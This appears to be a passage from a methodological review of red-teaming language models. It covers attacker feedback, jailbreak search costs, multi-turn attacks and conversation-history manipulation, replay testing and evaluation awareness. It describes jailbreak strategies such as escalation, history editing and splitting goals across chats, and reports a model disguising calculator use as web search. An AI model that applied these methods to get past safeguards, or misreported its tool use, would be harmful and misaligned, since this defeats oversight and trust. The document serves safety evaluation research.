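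There is some evidence for the second premise. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained attackers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. In early experiments, the reward came from a single detector, such as a program that searches replies for the control codes that change how a computer terminal behaves. The resulting attacks were simpler and more often exploited the detector. For example, one successful attack got the victim model to print a code for highlighting text, which matched the detector's search pattern but posed little danger.

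The same researchers found no significant exploitation when they used varied goals and had a language model judge each reply against a list of criteria for the goal. Showing an attacker its scores therefore seems riskiest when the judge is crude. Their attackers also trained on tens of thousands of prompts. An attacker that sees ten scores in one conversation has far less chance to discover a judge's quirks.

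The first premise is harder to defend. A real attacker can't consult the test's judge, but can often get better feedback by seeing what works. Someone who obtains a script can run it, and a fraudster can send a phishing email to a thousand people and count the replies. The lab that tried twelve thousand ways of extracting Claude's reasoning kept the ones that worked. ADVERSA's attacker is weaker in this respect than the people it represents. It can read a reply but can't run anything, so it may abandon an approach that needed only one correction to produce working code.

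Other tests assume a more capable attacker. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much worse Claude models answer difficult science questions under a jailbreak. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of presenting the questions and kept the best, to imitate an attacker who refines the method. The strongest model lost only 7.7% of its performance on average. But picking the best of the ten required the correct answers, which an attacker with a new question doesn't have. The attacker could practise first on questions with known answers, so the design may overestimate the attacker only slightly.

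An attacker can also adapt using the replies alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) describes a test of AI agents in which the attacker sees earlier replies and changes its approach, while the defending model remembers nothing. The attacker succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first message counted, so nearly all of any higher success rate must come from later rounds, either because the attacker learns from the replies or because it gets more tries. In ADVERSA, three of the four successes came in the first round, before the attacker had any replies or scores to learn from, so the results give little evidence of how hiding the scores affected the attacker.

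Hiding the scores removes an advantage that real attackers lack, but it doesn't supply the feedback they do have. A tester could provide that feedback separately, for example by letting the attacker run code in an isolated environment or consult a second judge that isn't used for the final scoring. The claim that hiding scores maintains an evaluation's ecological validity is too strong, because hiding them addresses only one of the ways the simulated attacker may be unrealistic. Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues dropped the claim from a later conference version of *ADVERSA*.

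### Attacks that never reach the victim model

Even after its extra training, ADVERSA's attacker refused to write an attack in three rounds, all against Gemini and all in conversations about malicious code. The victim model received no message in those rounds, but they still counted towards the limit of ten, which makes the model look more resistant than it is.

Owiredu-Ashley rightly reports this problem but overstates its size, writing that Gemini lost three of its "10 possible attack turns" across five conversations. Each conversation could last up to ten rounds, so the five allowed 50 turns. The conversations with Gemini averaged 8.2 rounds, or 41 in total, so the attacker lost 7% of its turns rather than 30%.

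An attacker model's refusals can distort a comparison between victim models. Suppose that two victims each comply with 5% of the attacks they receive, and that rounds are independent. If the attacker never refuses against the first model, the chance of at least one success in ten rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If it refuses in 30% of rounds against the second, the chance of success per round falls to 3.5%, and the chance over ten rounds to 30%. The second model then looks clearly safer, although the two are equally vulnerable. If the attacker refused in only 7% of rounds, the ten-round figure would be 38%, and few people would notice the difference.

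The conference version repeats that Gemini faced fewer effective attacks and so is not comparable with Claude, but its round-by-round results show that 38 attacks reached Gemini, 32 reached Claude and 42 reached GPT-5.2. Claude received the fewest because two of its conversations ended after one successful message, so the totals poorly measure how hard the attacker tried.

The refusals affected two conversations, in which Gemini received eight and nine messages instead of ten. If the missing messages had succeeded in both, Gemini's rate would have been 60%, the highest of the three. That is unlikely, because none of the 85 messages that came third or later in any conversation succeeded. The refusals could have mattered more if they had replaced an opening message.

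The cause of the refusals is uncertain, but Owiredu-Ashley suggests that something in Gemini's wording triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, Gemini gained protection that would not work against a human fraudster, who is unlikely to stop on moral grounds after a polite refusal. Attackers with safety training may also refuse most often when the goal is most harmful, which would make victim models look safest on those goals.

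The other failure appeared in trial runs of 30 rounds. After about 15 rounds, the attacker began to abandon its goal and copy the victim model's friendly tone. By rounds 20 to 30, it was writing messages such as "Thank you for your thoughtful insights." Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the attacker having trained only on single hostile messages, so that a long history of courteous text made its own writing more courteous. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten rounds and told the attacker not to compliment the victim model or mirror its tone.

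If an attacker stops attacking after round 15, a 30-round test contains only 15 rounds of attack, but the victim model appears to have withstood all 30. Drift can also distort comparisons between victim models. If the explanation is right, a model that refuses politely and at length may cause the attacker to drift sooner than one that refuses in five words, and so get a better score because of how it words its refusals. The victim models in ADVERSA refused more firmly in later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley takes this as a sign that they recognised the attack, but weakening attacks could produce the same pattern.

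Sometimes the attacker pursues the wrong goal from the start. Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model to turn each goal into detailed instructions for the attacker. For some goals, the instructions changed the goal so much that the attacker sought one thing while the detector looked for another. The success rate for these goals was zero before and after training, so it can't be used to assess the victim model.

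Conference slides by Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues include "characterize the attacker" among their rules for safety evaluation. A tester can do this by checking that the attacker produced each message and that the message pursues the assigned goal, then replacing those that fail until every victim model has received the same number of real attacks. Deleting the failed rounds from the calculation isn't enough, because they may be concentrated on the hardest goals or on one victim model.

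### Random search and expert search

An attacker that does its job may still be much less skilled than the people it represents. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much expertise matters by comparing randomly chosen attacks with those chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and text encoding, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A computer drew 1,000 combinations at random, and the red-teamer chose 500 from the same set.

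Timm and colleagues tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half of the requests ask for specific technical information without stating a purpose, and half are openly harmful. Because running everything would have cost too much, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they ran all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak, one that an attacker could reuse for most requests in that area, if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. The table gives the results for four companies' leading models in July 2026.

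| Victim model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

With half as many tries, the expert found about six times as many universal jailbreaks against Grok and thirteen times as many against Gemini (between seven and eight times as many overall). The expert's combinations of techniques were 12 times as likely to work against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. The expert relied on a few techniques that usually help and left out those that have no effect or make an attack less likely to work.

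Random search and the expert largely agreed on where the models were weak, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten model-area pairs. Random search may therefore be good enough for deciding which safeguards to fix first. It is a bad way to estimate what a skilled attacker would achieve, because its success rate was 1.8%, far below the expert's 46%.

The expert's 500 combinations were fixed in advance, not tailored to any model, and had to be spread evenly over 23 basic strategies. An attacker who read the replies and adjusted the attack would probably do better. The results also come from one expert, so they don't show how much experts differ.

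Each cost in the table is the total spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who needs only one. This is roughly the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of combinations tried before one works and the number of attempts per combination. A sensible attacker tries each combination on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about a hundred. If one combination in ten passes the first check, the attacker averages 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, attempts per combination, compared with 103 for an attacker who tests every combination in full.

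By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area, except in biology, where the testers found none. Without the quick first check, the costs are roughly five to eleven times higher. Knowing early whether an attack is working therefore saves an attacker a lot of money, which is another reason to allow a simulated attacker some feedback.

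For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is more than $14,200 in every area. This is a statistical lower bound based on the number of failed attempts, and it applies only to an attacker who searches this collection of techniques in the same way. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the victim model's responses because they are expensive to run on so many requests. Zhu and colleagues report that one automated adaptive attack got past the safeguards on three earlier Claude models at least 92% of the time.

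The dollar figures cover only the fees for using the models. They apply to an attacker who already has the researchers' software, and they leave out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues therefore suggest using them to compare models, not to estimate what a particular criminal would pay.

The automatic judge may also have undercounted successes, since it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that human reviewers identified overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a biological jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. This may partly explain why no biological jailbreaks were found for Grok and Gemini. It is less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because human reviewers found no successful attacks in 100 responses each from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

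### Trained attackers and human ones

Training can make a weak attacker much stronger, at least on the goals it trains for. Padmakumar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, and raised its attack success rate on those goals, mostly insults, slurs and similar content, from 34% to 85%. On new goals, such as malware and code that relies on nonexistent software packages, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, so the gap between 85% and 29% doesn't measure loss of skill alone. Still, a tester who reported only the 85% would overstate how well the attacker performs on a new kind of misuse.

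People can be, or appear to be, less effective attackers than machines. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), participants tried to provoke toxic replies from a model. None of them obtained a reply that a classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, although an automated attacker obtained many. But the classifier gave a rating of 99% to one reply to the automated attacker that politely explains that cats are not sentient and cannot be friends. The participants may have failed partly because they were looking for toxic text, rather than for any text the classifier would rate as toxic.

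Experts who attack models professionally or as a hobby are more capable, but their motives differ from those of criminals. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews, describes red-teaming as a manual team effort by people who want to find a model's limits and mean no harm. Because a fraudster only wants a usable email, expert red-teamers are a good stand-in for a patient, skilled attacker but may try unusual goals that criminals don't care about and skip the routine translation requests that are common in threat reports.

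Most of the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues used came from experts of this kind, who had submitted them to a company's reward programme or developed them for government institutes. Such a collection shows what skilled people can do against safeguards in use, but it cannot show how often ordinary users, who aren't attacking anything, run into trouble.

### Searching for ordinary requests

The publisher's readers might get a murderer's name from the chatbot without trying to. A tester could look for such failures before release by sending the model a fixed list of normal questions, but a few thousand questions will miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations. An automated search for the most damaging prompt will find failures more easily, but the prompt it finds may depend on odd wording that no user will ever type.

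*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of request instead of single prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many different messages fit each description, so a category that reliably produces bad responses in testing can also produce them for ordinary users. For the publisher, such a search might find that the chatbot reveals who the murderer is whenever a reader asks which characters return in the sequel.

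The method uses two small models trained on 1.4 million public user queries. One proposes categories and the other writes realistic queries that fit them. For each category, Rahn and colleagues generate 16 queries and collect the victim model's replies. A scoring model then rates how badly each reply breaks a given rule, such as one against encouraging illegal behaviour, and the category's score is the average of the 16 ratings.

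The paper compares two ways of searching for high-scoring categories. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories but leaves the model that writes the queries unchanged, so the queries stay natural. The second takes the five queries that have drawn the worst replies so far and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. This method then generates new queries from parts of that description, along with some from random categories, and repeats the process.

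Without further restrictions, both methods often find people who are plainly trying to misuse the model. To find surprising failures, Rahn and colleagues add a filter that gives the lowest score to any query that asks for bad behaviour too openly. With this filter, they found that GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when asked for a list of prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents for insurance money when asked for ten business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal.

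In tests on four models, with about 100,000 queries per search, both methods beat random sampling of categories in every case. Rahn and colleagues liken random sampling to simulating a deployment, so the result suggests that a directed search can find rare failures with much less testing. On the rule against advocating AI supremacy, for example, the best category for a small Llama model scored 2.9 with random sampling, compared with 11.7 and 10.9 with the two methods. These scores use the scoring model's own scale, are not percentages, and cannot be compared between rules.

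The score also leaves out how common a category is, so a more ordinary category with a lower score could easily affect more people. The expected number of failures is N × q × v, where N is the number of queries the model receives, q is the share that falls in the category and v is the share of those that lead to a bad reply. If a model gets ten million queries a day, one in a million fits the category and half of those go wrong, the expected number is five a day. The search favors severe and frequent failures within a category, but it doesn't estimate q. The car-business category specifies a minimalist style, a list, exactly ten items and brief descriptions, and each condition makes q smaller.

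## The conversation history given to the victim model

Because a chat model also receives the earlier messages, the same message can succeed as an attack in one conversation and fail in another. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write this as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

where M is the victim model, qₜ is the attacker's message in turn t and rₜ is the answer. Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation history, which contains every earlier message together with its answer. A tester who copies a real attacker's messages word for word still has to decide what goes into H.

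### Five ways to set the history

Suppose a reader is asking the publisher's chatbot about the lighthouse novel. The reader first asks who lives on the island, and the chatbot describes the characters. The reader then asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses to say. Finally, the reader asks which suspects the detective clears. The table shows five ways to test the chatbot's answer to this last question. All five include the publisher's instruction to the chatbot never to reveal the murderer.

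| Design | What the victim model sees before the last question | Real situation |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Nothing | The reader opens a new chat for every attempt |
| Full history | The question about the islanders and its answer, then the question about the murderer and the refusal | The reader keeps going in the same chat |
| Refused turns removed | The question about the islanders and its answer | The reader goes back and replaces the refused message |
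| Replay | Both earlier questions as a real reader typed them last year, with the answers last year's chatbot gave | An ordinary reader is partway through a conversation with the new chatbot |
| Written history | Questions and answers the tester made up, including one in which the chatbot agrees to discuss the ending | Someone with direct access to the model invents its earlier answers |

The last question looks harmless by itself. After a refused request for the murderer's name, it looks like another attempt to get the same secret, so the chatbot may be more careful. If the tester removes the refused request, the question follows only a friendly chat about the characters, and the chatbot may answer it freely. A history can contain both things that help the attacker and things that don't, so it is hard to predict which design will give the highest success rate.

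In a replay or a written history, the victim model receives answers it didn't write, formatted like its own. If last year's chatbot had let slip that the gardener was innocent, the new one would have to continue from there, even if it would never have revealed this itself.

### What a refused user can do next

Giving the victim model the full conversation history is realistic for a user who keeps arguing in the same chat. ADVERSA, the study of 15 conversations described in the previous section, uses this design, so each victim model receives all of its earlier answers, including refusals. But after a refusal, users may do better with other options in the ChatGPT and Claude apps, which let them open a new chat, edit an earlier message or ask for another answer. Editing a message removes the old version and everything after it from the history the model receives. Asking for another answer generates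 a new one without the refusal in the history. Both take a few seconds, so a test that allows only full history represents a user who persists in the same chat but makes little use of these features.

Other products give users fewer choices. A customer-service window may have no edit button, and a chatbot inside a messaging app may keep a single thread going for months. Giving the victim model the full history closely matches how these products work, at least until the conversation grows so long that the software has to shorten it. A new chat isn't always a clean start, because some products carry over details from earlier chats.

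Developers who connect their own software to a model through a programming interface have the most freedom to alter the conversation history, because their program typically sends the whole conversation with every request. It can leave out refusals or insert answers the model never gave. A written history is therefore realistic for an attacker with this access, but less so for someone typing into the publisher's website, where the publisher's software assembles the history.

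But even a website user can paste in an imitation conversation. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) tested an attack that splits a harmful question into fragments. It compared sending the fragments in a live conversation, in a single plain message, and in a single input formatted as a conversation, with typical model answers filled in. The plain message worked less well than the live conversation, though still fairly well on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The imitation conversation worked better than the plain message. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that invented answers can partly substitute for real ones.

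Automated attacks often edit the history too. Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks using a scheme in which the attacker can respond to each answer by continuing, rewording the current message, going back to an earlier turn or stopping. Rewording resembles using the edit button, and going back to the first turn resembles starting a new chat. Of the five published attacks they studied, three base this choice on whether the model refused. A tester who reports a multi-turn success rate for one of these attacks may be describing conversations from which most refusals have been removed.

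An attacker can also split a goal across several chats. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, distinguishes attacks within one session from attacks that use unconnected sessions and combine the answers elsewhere. For example, a reader trying to identify the murderer in a mystery could ask in one chat who was on the island at midnight and in another who owned a boat. Neither chat has any history of the other, and neither answer identifies the murderer by itself, so a judge has to score the combined answers.

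### ADVERSA's scores round by round

ADVERSA shows how hard it is to infer a conversation's effect from its scores. The judges scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) without seeing the earlier replies, and the median score counted. In the first round, the three successful replies got a 5 from every judge. Twelve conversations continued to the second round. In one of them, GPT-5.2 went from a refusal that had scored 1, 2 and 1 to a phishing email that scored 4, 5 and 4. None of the 11 conversations that reached a third round succeeded. Their scores varied at first and settled between 1 and 2 by rounds six to ten.

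A test with only one message per goal would have found three of the four successes. Even the fourth may not have needed the conversation, because the message about a security awareness simulation might have worked at the start of a new chat. Sending that message alone a few times would have shown whether it did.

Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the opening approach may matter more than persistence for these goals. Each victim model's average score falls or stays flat after the second round. But a conversation stops when the attack succeeds, so the later averages cover only the conversations in which earlier attempts failed.

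This can produce a decline even if no model becomes firmer. Suppose the 11 conversations that never succeed average 1.5 in every round. In round one, the three successes score 5 and GPT-5.2's first reply scores 1, so the overall average is (3 × 5 + 1 + 11 × 1.5)/15, or 2.2. In round two, it is (4 + 11 × 1.5)/12, or 1.7. From round three, it is 1.5, almost a third lower than in round one, although the average for the 11 conversations hasn't changed.

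The same problem affects success rates. ADVERSA's attacker succeeded in 20% of conversations in the first round, 8% of those left in the second and none after that. Suppose that half of a tester's goals have a 50% chance of success in every round and the other half have none. The success rate among the remaining conversations would be 25% in the first round, 17% in the second and 10% in the third, because the easy goals succeed and drop out. Each easy goal that remains is still as likely to succeed as it was at the start, but a reader might conclude from the falling rate that persistence stops working.

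Comparing the same 11 conversations at the beginning and the end avoids this problem, and their scores also settle near refusal, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. A history full of refusals may make another refusal more likely, in addition to the possibilities already mentioned, that the models recognised the attack or that the attacks grew weaker.

A tester could separate the effect of the attacker's message from that of the history by sending the round-eight message to the victim model many times, both with and without the seven earlier exchanges. If the model refuses equally often either way, the message is probably weak. If it refuses more often with the history, the history is making the model more resistant. The tester could then replace the earlier exchanges with refusals on an unrelated subject to see whether refusals have this effect regardless of subject.

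### More turns also mean more attempts

Many studies compare single-message attacks with attacks spread over several turns, and the multi-turn attacks usually succeed much more often. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. It attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt and a gradual weakening of the model's defences. But an attacker with five turns also gets five answers, any of which can count as a success.

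If each answer had an independent 35% chance of success, an attacker sending the same kind of message in five new chats would succeed on 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of the goals, slightly more than the five-turn conversation achieved. That estimate is too high, because some goals are harder than others. At the opposite extreme, if 35% of the goals always worked and the rest never did, four more tries would add nothing. The success rate for five separate tries could therefore be between 35% and 88%, and the conversation itself could have added between 0 and 51 percentage points.

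Repeating an attack can greatly increase its chance of success. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran conversations from an older dataset, RedQueen, against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to one of the paper's judges, 38% succeeded on the first try and 78% at least once in five tries. The script was the same each time, so the gain came from randomness in the model's answers.

The two sides of a comparison can also differ in who writes the messages. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people holding conversations succeeded on more than 70% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while automated single messages had single-digit success rates against strong defences. The people may have done better because they held conversations, because they were human, or both.

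MultiBreak contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. Song and colleagues find that the advantage over single messages grows with the number of turns. In one category of harm, the success rate for six turns is 44.8 percentage points higher than for a single message. There are several reasons to discount these figures. A newly written conversation entered the dataset only if it succeeded with at least 75% of the combinations of victim model and judge used to build the dataset, so weaker conversations had already been filtered out. A different program wrote the single messages. The 44.8-point gain also comes from a comparison of the five categories in which single messages did worst, and choosing categories that way would tend to make longer conversations look better by chance alone.

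A smaller experiment is more informative because it uses 50 harmful requests from outside the dataset. Song and colleagues first sent each request unchanged, then had their trained attackers turn it into conversations.

| Victim model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

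Conversations succeed more often than single messages on all three models, but by only three points on one, and making them longer lowers the success rate on Llama. The 8% baseline is uncertain because it represents only four successes in 50 requests. The single messages are also plain requests with no attempt at persuasion, which gives the conversations an advantage unrelated to their length.

The scripts can also be unrealistic, because the user's next message is the same whatever the victim model has just written. The model sees a full history that includes its own answers, but a script may thank it for its detailed information right after it refuses, which a real attacker is unlikely to do. This could make scripted conversations weaker than real ones, or easier for the model to recognise.

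### Giving both attackers the same number of answers

In a fair comparison, two attackers get the same number of answers from the victim model, say ten. One uses them in a single conversation, and the other uses them in ten new chats, carrying over what it learns. The goals, the attacker model and the judge are the same, and a goal counts as reached if any of the ten answers succeeds. Any difference in success rates then comes from what the victim model can see. A third attacker could use its ten answers in one chat but delete refusals from the conversation history.

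No study described here runs exactly this comparison, but several control part of it. Zhang and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks with up to 50 exchanges per goal, and then with a limit of ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of Chain of Attack fell from 81% to 46%, and that of X-Teaming, which uses several attacker models together, fell from 57% to 32%. Crescendo, which moves gradually from harmless topics towards the goal, stayed at about 24%. Much of the success of the first two attacks therefore depended on extra attempts, some of them in new conversations. Since all five attacks use several turns, the experiment doesn't show whether a conversation is more effective than separate messages.

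Li and colleagues compared three ways of making the same harmful requests. The attacker asked directly, repeated the request with small changes after each refusal, or began with safe related topics and gradually worked up to the request. The repeated requests took about as many turns as the gradual approach.

| Victim model | Asked once | Repeated | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
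| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added only two to six points, so extra turns by themselves explain little of the gradual approach's advantage. But the repeated requests were made in the same conversation, after a growing number of refusals, and might have succeeded more often in new chats. The gradual approach also uses different wording, and its final message might have worked without the earlier ones.

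Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the history more cleanly. The attacker asked a series of preliminary questions, each graded for how malicious it was, and then made a harmful request from a standard list. The number of turns was always the same. On Llama 3, the final success rate was 82% when the questions became steadily more malicious, 46% when they all stayed mild, and 48% when they came in a mixed order. This is good evidence that the content of a history can change the outcome even when the number of attempts stays the same.

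The effect varies a lot between models. Mild questions worked as well as increasingly malicious ones on two small Vicuna models, and the mixed order did as well on Mistral, although Li and colleagues describe the steady increase in maliciousness as strongest on all seven models.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also finds large differences between models when comparing single-message attacks with conversations. The single-message methods can revise a message after it fails, so the comparison is fairer than one attempt against five. Against Qwen2.5 7B, the best single-message method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 69–74% of goals, depending on the set of goals, compared with 48–64% for Crescendo. Against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 3–5%, while a conversational method called ActorAttack reached 27–41%. A tester who used only single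 messages would have concluded that gpt-oss-20b was nearly immune to these attacks.

### How much of the history an attack needs

An attacker may need a long conversation to discover a message that works, but not to use it. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by sending only the last k messages of successful attacks, unchanged, in a new conversation and letting the victim model write new answers. An attack's effective horizon is the smallest k that restores about its original score. If an attack took five messages but the last two are enough, its effective horizon is two.

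They applied this to attacks of up to five turns by X-Teaming and another method, TROJail. Among successful two-turn attacks, the effective horizon averaged 73% of the full length for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail. Since a two-turn attack can score only 50% or 100%, the last message alone was enough in about 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail. For longer attacks, the average was roughly half to three fifths of the messages. In a larger run, 111 successful five-turn attacks needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three.

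These figures may exaggerate how much history an attacker can do without. The victim model's answers are partly random and each shorter version is another chance to succeed, so choosing the shortest version that works favours versions that succeeded by chance. An attack that no version can reproduce has no effective horizon, so it can't raise the average. Wei and colleagues point out that the removed messages may also have been necessary for finding the later ones. A company that blocks an attacker's early messages could therefore still prevent an attack whose final message works alone.

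He and colleagues removed earlier exchanges one at a time and had the victim model answer the attacker's last message again. In successful attacks, removing an exchange made the final answer safe in 47% of cases. In failed attacks, removing an exchange made the final answer harmful in only 6% of cases, so the attack's failure rarely depended on a single earlier exchange. Some of these changes will be due to chance. If the model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time with the complete history, a new answer will be safe 40% of the time even when the missing exchange had no effect. Having the model answer again with the complete history would show how much of the 47% is due to chance.

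Removing one exchange is also weak evidence of what removing all the refusals would do, since a conversation with six refusals still has five after the cut. Wei and colleagues come closer to testing that with attacks that had failed after five turns. They gave each attack five more turns, in which the attacker either continued the failed conversation, went back to its most successful turn and kept everything before it, or went back to that turn and kept only the messages needed to reach the same score.

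With X-Teaming, continuing the conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six victim models. Going back raised it by 10.5 points, and going back with a shortened history raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the success rate was 14% after five turns. It rose to 22% with the full failed conversation and 34% with the shortened one. Finding the shortened history takes trial runs on the victim model, so an attacker who uses it probably gets more answers in total, but the shortened history had an advantage on every model and with a second attack method.

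If an app lets users edit earlier messages, a test that always keeps the full history may underestimate a determined attacker. The underestimate could be largest for models that rarely comply after an early refusal. He and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could still succeed after a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An early refusal may only mean that the attacker's goal is hard to achieve, but it may also make later refusals more likely, in which case starting a new chat would help the attacker considerably. Testing with both the full history and the history most favourable to the attacker that the product allows would show how much the choice matters.

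### Replaying recorded conversations

All these tests use invented conversations, but a developer with records of real ones can use those instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI did this to estimate how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use, rather than to attack it.

Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after automatically removing identifying information. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. They then use an automated audit to search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, set fixed grading instructions for each kind, and calculate how often it occurs. If the company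 releases the model, they grade its real conversations the same way and compare the rates.

In the publisher's case, a real reader might have asked last year's chatbot about the islanders, then the murderer, then the cleared suspects. The new chatbot would receive all three questions and that chatbot's first two answers, and would write only the third answer. The questions are as realistic as possible because a reader really asked them. The borrowed answers make the test less realistic, because the new chatbot might have described the islanders differently, or refused so clearly that the reader gave up before the third question.

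Replaying an old model's answers to a new model can bias a red-team result in either direction. If the old model refused an early request that the new one would have granted, the replay contains a refusal that real users of the new model wouldn't see, and the new model may look safer than it is. If the old model gave a harmful answer, the new one has to continue a conversation that already contains it, and may look less safe than it is.

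Williams and colleagues measured the size of this problem for GPT-5.4, the successor to GPT-5.2. For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared three rates: the rate when GPT-5.4 continued users' earlier conversations with GPT-5.2, the rate when it continued conversations from its own period of use, and the rate in its real answers. They express the difference between any two rates as the larger divided by the smaller, so a factor of 1 means the two rates are equal.

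Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 12 of every 100,000 replayed answers when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, in 20 when it continues its own, and in 15 in real use. The first two rates differ only in the source of the conversations, so using GPT-5.2's conversations introduces an error of 20/12, or a factor of 1.7. The remaining error of 20/15, or a factor of 1.3, comes from differences between the test and the real product, such as software that runs the model differently or web tools that return different results. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 12 is off by a factor of only 1.25.

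In the actual results, the mismatch between test and product caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned a habit called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. If the test conditions had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error for any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5. (How well the forecasts did overall is a matter for the section on comparing tests with real traffic.)

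A factor of 2.5 is small enough for many purposes, such as detecting a hundredfold increase in a rare kind of harm, but it could easily reverse the order of two similar models. It may also partly reflect differences in what users asked about in GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's periods, which the comparison can't separate from the effect of the borrowed answers. A tester could isolate that effect by taking one set of user messages and having each model write all the earlier answers, though some of the users' replies would then no longer make sense.

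The error might be much larger in other settings. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models from one company and probably answer most questions in similar ways. The measurements also come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. Someone planning serious misuse might well prefer one of these options, so the recorded conversations may contain few of the histories that matter most to a red team.

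Replay also stops after one new answer. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but they were estimating misbehaviour in ordinary use. An attacker reacts to each answer, and the new model's answer may allow a follow-up attack that the old model's did not. A red team could replay the opening of a recorded conversation and then let a simulated attacker take over. The opening would resemble real use more closely than one the tester made up, and the attacker could respond to the new model's answers. The test would still need a rule for what the attacker may do after a refusal, and that rule should match what the product allows. If real users can edit their messages, the simulated attacker should be able to as well.

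## Whether the victim model can tell that it is being tested

An attacker model can take over a real conversation and still write messages that no reader would. Suppose the publisher's chatbot receives a neatly formatted request for the culprit's name, with the novel's title in capitals and an instruction to answer in one word. The chatbot may treat this as a test of whether it keeps secrets, and decline. A reader who asks for the name in a rambling message might get it. The result would then show how the chatbot behaves in what it takes to be a test, but the publisher wants to know how it behaves with readers. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

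### Demand characteristics

Psychologists have long had this problem with human subjects. In 1962 Martin Orne coined the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let a subject guess what an experimenter is looking for. He thought most volunteers act on their guess because they want to be good subjects. In one of his demonstrations, people added up numbers for hours and tore up each finished sheet, apparently because they assumed the task had some scientific purpose. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, draw the parallel with language models, which may also change their behaviour if they recognise an evaluation and infer its criteria.

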